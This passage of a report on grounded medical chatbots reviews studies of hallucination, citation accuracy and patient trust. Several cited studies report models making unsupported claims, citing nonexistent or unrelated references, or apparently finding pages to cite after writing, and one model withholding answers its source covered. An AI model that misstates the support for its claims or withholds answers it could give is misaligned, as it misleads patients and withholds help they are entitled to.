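When the search misses the right passage, it may return nothing useful or something misleading, which is much more dangerous. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models on general-knowledge questions and told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. With the relevant passages removed, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. With a relevant passage changed to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted mistake. An outdated guideline could mislead a model in the same way, because it also appears to answer the question.

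The retrieved passages may also disagree. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), five models' health answers became less similar to the reference answers when the retrieved documents contradicted each other.

Errors can also arise when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse in such cases even when told to rely only on the passage. This seems at odds with the trial experiment, where models readily accepted mustard gas as a treatment. A possible explanation is that training interferes most when the model has learned a specific different answer. A model that has often seen an old dose in training may still give it when the passage states a new one, but it is unlikely to have learned about any trial of mustard gas for that condition.

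Sometimes the model hardly uses the passage. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes models that relied on familiar diagnostic patterns instead of checking the retrieved evidence. Some got the right answer that way, and a test that measured only accuracy would count those answers as successes.

Models also tend to answer every part of a question, even when the source covers only some of it. Mohammadi gave two models three-part questions and text that often covered only one or two of the parts. When not told to keep to the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B made them about 90%. A worried patient may well ask a health chatbot about a drug's dose, its side effects and a planned holiday in one message.

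Tests with medical material show the same tendency. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), four models given a patient's full record still answered 9% to 30% of the questions that the record could not answer. About half of these answers gave made-up values. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), human annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38.

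A model may also have to combine several correct sources. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a system on 213 prescriptions, with and without giving it drug information. With the information, the share of prescriptions for which the system hallucinated fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. Eight of the ten remaining errors involved drug interactions, mostly in patients taking more than two drugs. The model apparently went beyond what the separate package inserts supported.

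### Ten answers at 4%

An error rate of 4% sounds low, but people often ask a chatbot more than one question. If each answer has a 4% chance of containing a hallucination and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in ten answers is:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34

About a third of people who ask ten questions would therefore get at least one hallucination. After 17 questions, more than half would. At the 42% hallucination rate for answers from memory, almost everyone would get one within ten questions.

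Errors in a real conversation are probably correlated. If the search finds the wrong guideline at the start, several answers may repeat the same mistake, while another patient gets ten good answers. Fewer patients would then see an error, but those who did would see more of them, and the repetition might make the mistake more convincing. Not every hallucination is dangerous, but the 4% figure excludes omissions, which were the more common problem in the breast cancer study.

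### Problems in measuring hallucination

Researchers define hallucination differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. Vollmer and colleagues counted answers with at least one false or fabricated claim. *Large language models in healthcare* includes a definition that also covers omitting safety-critical information, such as a reason not to take a drug. By that definition, some of the incomplete breast cancer answers would be hallucinations even though everything in them was true.

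The error rate also depends on whether researchers count answers or statements. If each answer contains 20 independent statements and 4% of answers contain an error, only about one statement in 500 is wrong, and a company could truthfully advertise the same system as 99.8% accurate.

Experts and automated judges can give very different results. In the autumn comparison, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers from memory and 7.3% of the guideline system's answers, which would suggest that grounding increased hallucinations. In the paired experiment, the judge found them in 36% of Mistral's answers from memory. The surgeons' overall rate in that experiment was 16.5%, close to the judge's 18.2%, so they probably applied a stricter standard than in autumn.

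Changing the judge can also change the result. When Mohammadi told Claude Haiku 4.5 to use only the supplied text, one judge found unsupported additions in 2% of the parts that the text covered, while a stronger judge found them in 17% of the same parts. He also tried RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness measure, on 20 answers. None got a perfect score, not even the five he considered clean, partly because RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement and so penalised the model for abstaining correctly.

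Many studies don't report enough for readers to judge whether their measurements are reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that 94 of the 157 studies in their review used human evaluation, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Of the 41 studies that used an automated judge, only 15 reported a safeguard against bias. Only nine of the 157 studies tested how systems handle conflicting evidence.

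### What reduces the remaining errors

The easiest remedy to try is telling the model to answer only from the supplied text and to say which parts of the question it doesn't cover. In Mohammadi's test, this reduced unsupported claims about uncovered parts from 71% to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 90% to 6% for Llama. But Llama also became too cautious, withholding answers to 7% of the parts that the text did cover. The test had only 30 cases, none about health, and the instruction won't help when the text itself is wrong.

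The evidence for requiring citations is weaker. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, gave six models 500 medical exam questions with textbook passages. When the instructions required a citation for every claim, 87% to 88% of the sentences from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 still counted as unsupported. Some models answered from memory when the passages did not support the answer, or cited passages that didn't exist.

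The software compared short strings of letters and counted a sentence as unsupported if it wasn't similar enough to any passage. A good paraphrase could fail this test, and a sentence that had lost the word "not" could pass, so those percentages don't mean that most of the sentences were false. Pawlik and Deniziak's measurements don't establish their conclusion that citations make answers safer.

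They also tried asking for detailed step-by-step reasoning, which lowered accuracy in all six models and produced even more unsupported sentences. Longer answers generally had a larger share of unsupported sentences. Vollmer and colleagues likewise found that longer answers were more likely to contain a hallucination. Asking for shorter answers might therefore help, but a model told to be brief may leave out a warning.

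Another remedy is to check the draft before the patient sees it. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes Med-RISE, which searches a medical store and a list of 200 approved websites, then drafts an answer. A model splits the draft into claims, compares each with outside sources and keeps only those it labels true. It then applies 24 safety rules, such as recommending that the patient see a professional when appropriate.

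In 2024, the team tested four models on 600 medical exam questions and 200 questions about research abstracts. With Med-RISE, GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 35.3% to 22.5% and GPT-3.5's from 56.3% to 38.6%. Two physicians sorted the errors in a sample of 200 answers with Med-RISE and 200 without:

| Type of error | Without Med-RISE | With Med-RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 42.5% | 21.5% |
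| Fabricates facts | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Contradicts the supplied context | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Reasons inconsistently | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| Departs from the instructions | 11.5% | 7.5% |

Contradictions of known facts fell the most, while fabrications fell by less than a third. But the team never tested the system with the search on and the final check off, so the search may account for most of the improvement. A filter that only removes false claims also can't add a missing warning.

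Setiawan measured one check separately. The model answered once with the passages and once from memory, and abstained if it was confident in the answer from memory and the two answers disagreed. This reduced answers to misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. In medicine, the check would also tend to block updated guidelines when they contradict the model's answer from memory, which is when they are most useful.

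Returning an expert's answer word for word prevents invented details, but the answer may still be out of date or meant for someone else.

Both German teams recommend human oversight, but neither measured how many errors it would catch. CataractBot's staff rejected 18% of its drafts, so review does change what patients read, but that figure doesn't tell us how many bad drafts the staff approved. If reviewers caught 80% of hallucinations (a hypothetical figure), the rate would fall from 4% to 0.8%, and the chance of at least one hallucination in ten answers would fall from 34% to about 8%.

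Reviewers make mistakes too. In one round of Mohammadi's test, he and the automated judge disagreed about 12 of 30 parts, and on a second look he found that he had been wrong about five of them. A reviewer who reads only the draft can easily miss an omission. Reviewers would probably do better if they also had the source passage, the patient's question and a short list of the warnings that the answer must include.

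## Whether readers have reason to believe a sourced answer

An answer is credible if there is good reason to believe it, whether or not people actually do. The last premise in the case for grounding is that readers can check the answer, which is a claim about credibility. If that premise holds, citations should help readers tell good answers from bad ones, not just make them trust every answer more.

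### When a citation is evidence

A citation is a reason to believe an answer only if right answers have citations more often than wrong ones do. In terms of odds:

odds of being right, given a citation = odds before seeing it × (share of right answers with a citation / share of wrong answers with a citation)

If right and wrong answers have citations equally often, the fraction is 1 and the citation shouldn't change anyone's mind.

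The chatbot in Kelly (2025), *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, does well on this test. It answers from three documents about diabetes and has instructions to name the document and page. If it can't find the answer there, it has to warn that it used general knowledge and can't be certain the information is clinically valid. Two endocrinologists judged its answers to 44 questions:

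| | Fully appropriate | Not fully appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Cited a document | 30 | 2 |
| Gave the warning | 6 | 6 |

Of the 44 answers, 36 were fully appropriate, so before a reader sees the source line, the odds that an answer is fully appropriate are 4.5 to 1. Citations appeared on 83% of the appropriate answers and 25% of the others, a ratio of 3.3, so a citation raises the odds to 15 to 1. The numbers are small, and the questions outside the documents may have been harder, but the citation is informative either way. Kelly concludes that the design enhances trust, although no patients took part.

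### Checking whether a source supports a statement

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation.

A cited source needs to be relevant as well as real. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested models on rare nerve and muscle diseases. When told to cite its sources, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 PubMed reference numbers, of which 5.9% did not exist and 78.9% belonged to real papers on unrelated subjects. A reader who checked only that each paper existed would have accepted 94% of the references, though only 15.3% were relevant.

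A reputable publisher isn't enough reason to believe an answer either. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) reports that over 75% of the 615 sources ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited for 100 health questions came from established institutions, a category that included Wikipedia. *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google* (Smick, Ayoola and colleagues, 2026) graded references by type of publisher, from .com sites at the bottom to peer-reviewed sources at the top. Neither measure shows whether the cited page contains the claim.

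To check whether sources support an answer, researchers split it into statements, open the sources cited for each one, and judge whether the text supports it. Suppose a chatbot cites the American blood pressure table for three statements: that people with high blood pressure should avoid ibuprofen when possible, that it can harm the kidneys of someone on lisinopril, and that paracetamol has a daily limit of just under 4 grams. The table supports the first and third but doesn't mention kidneys. Two-thirds of the statements are supported, but the answer is fully supported only if all of them are.

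Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Communications*) automated this procedure in a system called SourceCheckup. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support and nearly half of answers were not fully supported, which put it at the better end of this range.

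Those models are now old, but newer systems still have the problem. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 questions from HealthBench to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. A classifier called HallOumi compared the statements with the cited pages:

| Result | Share of 24,060 statements |
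|---|---|
| Cited page supports the statement | 23.8% |
| Cited page does not support it | 26.8% |
| Factual statement with no citation | 20.8% |
| Support unclear because a cited page was unreadable | 10.9% |
| Heading or conversational text | 17.8% |

The classifier, HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. The team checked 100 statements by hand, found that HallOumi was too strict, and adjusted the estimate to 56.7%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

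Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the Overviews against HealthBench's physician-written checklists. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy (a correlation of 0.01). Those with citations earned 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those without earned 40.4%. On these figures, the presence of a citation alone gave readers no reason to believe an Overview. Possible explanations are that Gemini writes mostly from what it learned in training, or that it finds pages to cite after writing.

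Checking a citation can still be useful, because a supported statement is probably more likely to be true than an unsupported one if the source is sound. The researchers didn't test this, since they compared whole answers. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost, and checking the statements in an answer can't reveal what it left out.

ChatGPT seems to be citing better sources, though they may not support its claims any better. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked it the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026, and asked for references after each answer. The share of high-quality sources rose from 77.4% to 96.9%. The share that fully supported the claims they were cited for rose from 80.1% to 86.4%, which could be due to chance. In 2026, for example,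 ChatGPT cited a US Food and Drug Administration page on screening tissue donors to support advice on where to find a sperm bank.

The 86.4% for ChatGPT and the 56.7% for AI Overviews are not directly comparable. The urologists counted sources instead of statements. They also took their questions from a patient leaflet, so the questions were more orderly than many in HealthBench.

### Showing the exact words

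A link to a long guideline leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. A system can save them the trouble by quoting it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether models can do this well. They gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines, including the 2025 one on blood pressure, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked that the quotations were genuine, and a model judged whether they supported the whole claim. The judge then searched the rest of the supplied text for evidence missing from the quotations. Results for four of the models on 222 questions were:

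| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the failures were partial. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The passage it quoted gave the dose and purpose but not the starting week. A reader who saw most of the sentence confirmed could easily assume the rest was too.

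The wider search shows that Claude Opus 5 usually had the evidence but quoted too little of it. It wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but scored lower even on claims of similar length. Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them but didn't close the gap. The ranking is probably sound, because the judge agreed closely with two of the researchers (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81). However, a model wrote the questions from the guidelines, and real questions would be harder.

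A good quotation from the guideline lets readers check the answer by comparing two sentences instead of searching the whole document, but it can't show that the guideline itself is right.

### What citations and labels do to trust

Citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people typed questions on any subject into a website and rated ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, which the website added after ChatGPT had written the answer by searching Google for matching pages. Some participants instead saw links chosen at random from other people's questions.

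People trusted answers more when the answers had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. A link to an unrelated page gives readers no reason to believe an answer, so the trust added by random citations was unjustified.

The effect was small. The test comparing zero, one and five citations gave F = 10.23 with 2 and 3,037 degrees of freedom, which can be converted into the share of the variation in ratings that the number of citations explains:

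(2 × 10.23) / (2 × 10.23 + 3,037) = 0.007

That is 0.7%, so most of the variation had other causes. The test also seems to have treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten. Treating them this way would make the result look more certain than it is.

Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), which is more worrying for the premise. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see a web address. Even if participants had recognised every bad source they checked, they would have missed about nine in ten. Ding and colleagues also found lower trust in the answers that people checked. Doubt may have led people to check, or the web address may have put them off. People might check more carefully when their health is at stake, but this experiment can't show that.

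Truthfully telling readers that a doctor reviewed an AI answer may not persuade them to trust it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical advice and told them it came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI. People considered the advice less reliable and were less willing to follow it when told that AI had any part in it, even alongside a physician. However, "a physician working with AI" is not quite the same label as "reviewed by a doctor".

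Without such labels, people may trust bad advice too readily. Surgeons in the oral cancer experiment could recognise grounded answers by their style, but the public has trouble telling even accurate answers from inaccurate ones. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 people rate answers from doctors and a language model without telling them which were which. Participants found the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

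### Patients asking about a hip replacement

In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) tested grounding with patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Thirty-six patients could ask questions before agreeing to a hip replacement. A doctor answered the first 12 patients, ordinary ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered the next 12, and the last 12 had a version grounded in the hospital's document of common questions and answers. In both ChatGPT groups, a doctor typed in the questions and read the answers aloud.

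| | Doctor only | Ordinary ChatGPT | Grounded ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 20 | 39 | 52 |
| Average length of answer | – | 283 words | 91 words |
| Doctors' rating for accuracy (1 to 5) | – | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Answers with hallucinations | – | 15 (38%) | 5 (10%) |

Patients with the grounded version asked the most questions but heard fewer words, about 390 each compared with 920 for ordinary ChatGPT. Short answers may have encouraged more questions or left more to ask about. The difference between 39 and 52 questions could also be due to chance.

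After the questions, all three groups were similarly satisfied with how well informed they felt and how much information they had received. More than a third of ordinary ChatGPT's answers contained hallucinations, but the patients who heard them had not yet been told what was wrong, because the doctors corrected the chatbots' mistakes only at the end of the session.

Some of the errors would have been very hard for a patient to notice. One chatbot answer about a dislocated hip said that doctors take an X-ray after putting the joint back, but they must take one beforehand to rule out a fracture. The researchers classed this error as alarming. The grounded version still made such errors. Two of its five hallucinations were alarming, and four of the five were in answers to questions that the hospital's document didn't cover.

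The paper's abstract reports that patients were significantly more satisfied with the grounded version than with ordinary ChatGPT. But the tests compared ratings within each group, before and after patients used the chatbot. Ratings rose significantly in the grounded group but not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the groups. Each group had only 12 patients, and they were not randomly assigned, so a modest difference could exist in either direction.

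The doctor's presence may also have made the chatbots seem more trustworthy. Patients in every group said they would rather have a doctor with less accurate information than a more accurate AI alone, though Donner and colleagues call this preference only slight to moderate.

### What a patient and a clinician can check

A guideline link and a named expert's answer allow different checks, and a clinician can make more of both:

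| | Guideline link | Named expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient can usually check** | Who published it, its date, and whether similar words appear in it | Who the expert is, their qualifications, and whether the question matches their own |
| **Clinician can also check** | The grade, the evidence behind it, exceptions, and whether it suits this patient | Whether the advice agrees with current guidelines and omits any important warning |
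| **Hard for either to check** | Whether the committee missed or misjudged a study | What evidence the expert relied on, unless the answer gives it |

A matching phrase can mislead a patient who follows a guideline link. When asked whether type 2 diabetes can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones, Kelly's chatbot answered that ketoacidosis "may not always be accompanied by ketones". It cited page 30 of an Irish guide for professionals, where almost the same words appear, but there they describe a different condition, named in brackets. The endocrinologists saw the mistake at once because ketoacidosis always involves ketones. A patient who opened the page would probably have trusted the wrong answer more.

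Clinicians can compare an answer with what they already know. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, who checked answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, asked the model further questions, and looked at its sources. A doctor's knowledge is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the source, but a doctor who learned the old advice may reject a correct answer based on the new guideline. A link to the guideline is more useful to that doctor than to most patients.

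An expert's answer to the patient's question, such as Patient.info's page on lisinopril and ibuprofen, needs less interpretation than a table written for clinicians. The patient has good reason to believe the answer as long as a model hasn't rewritten it.

Either kind of source can also take too long to check. Peng and Feng argue that a source is traceable in practice only if the reader can follow and understand it with reasonable effort. The AI Overviews that included citations had 8.5 sources on average. If each page takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take 17 minutes, and few people will do that for an answer they can read in about a minute. A developer could instead show one full quotation beside each important claim, with the document's date and the group of patients it applies to.

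Patients who can't judge the medical content may still have good reason to believe an answer if the developer publishes an error rate based on clinicians' checks. They would be relying on the system's record, much as they rely on a doctor's when they take the doctor's advice without reading the guideline.
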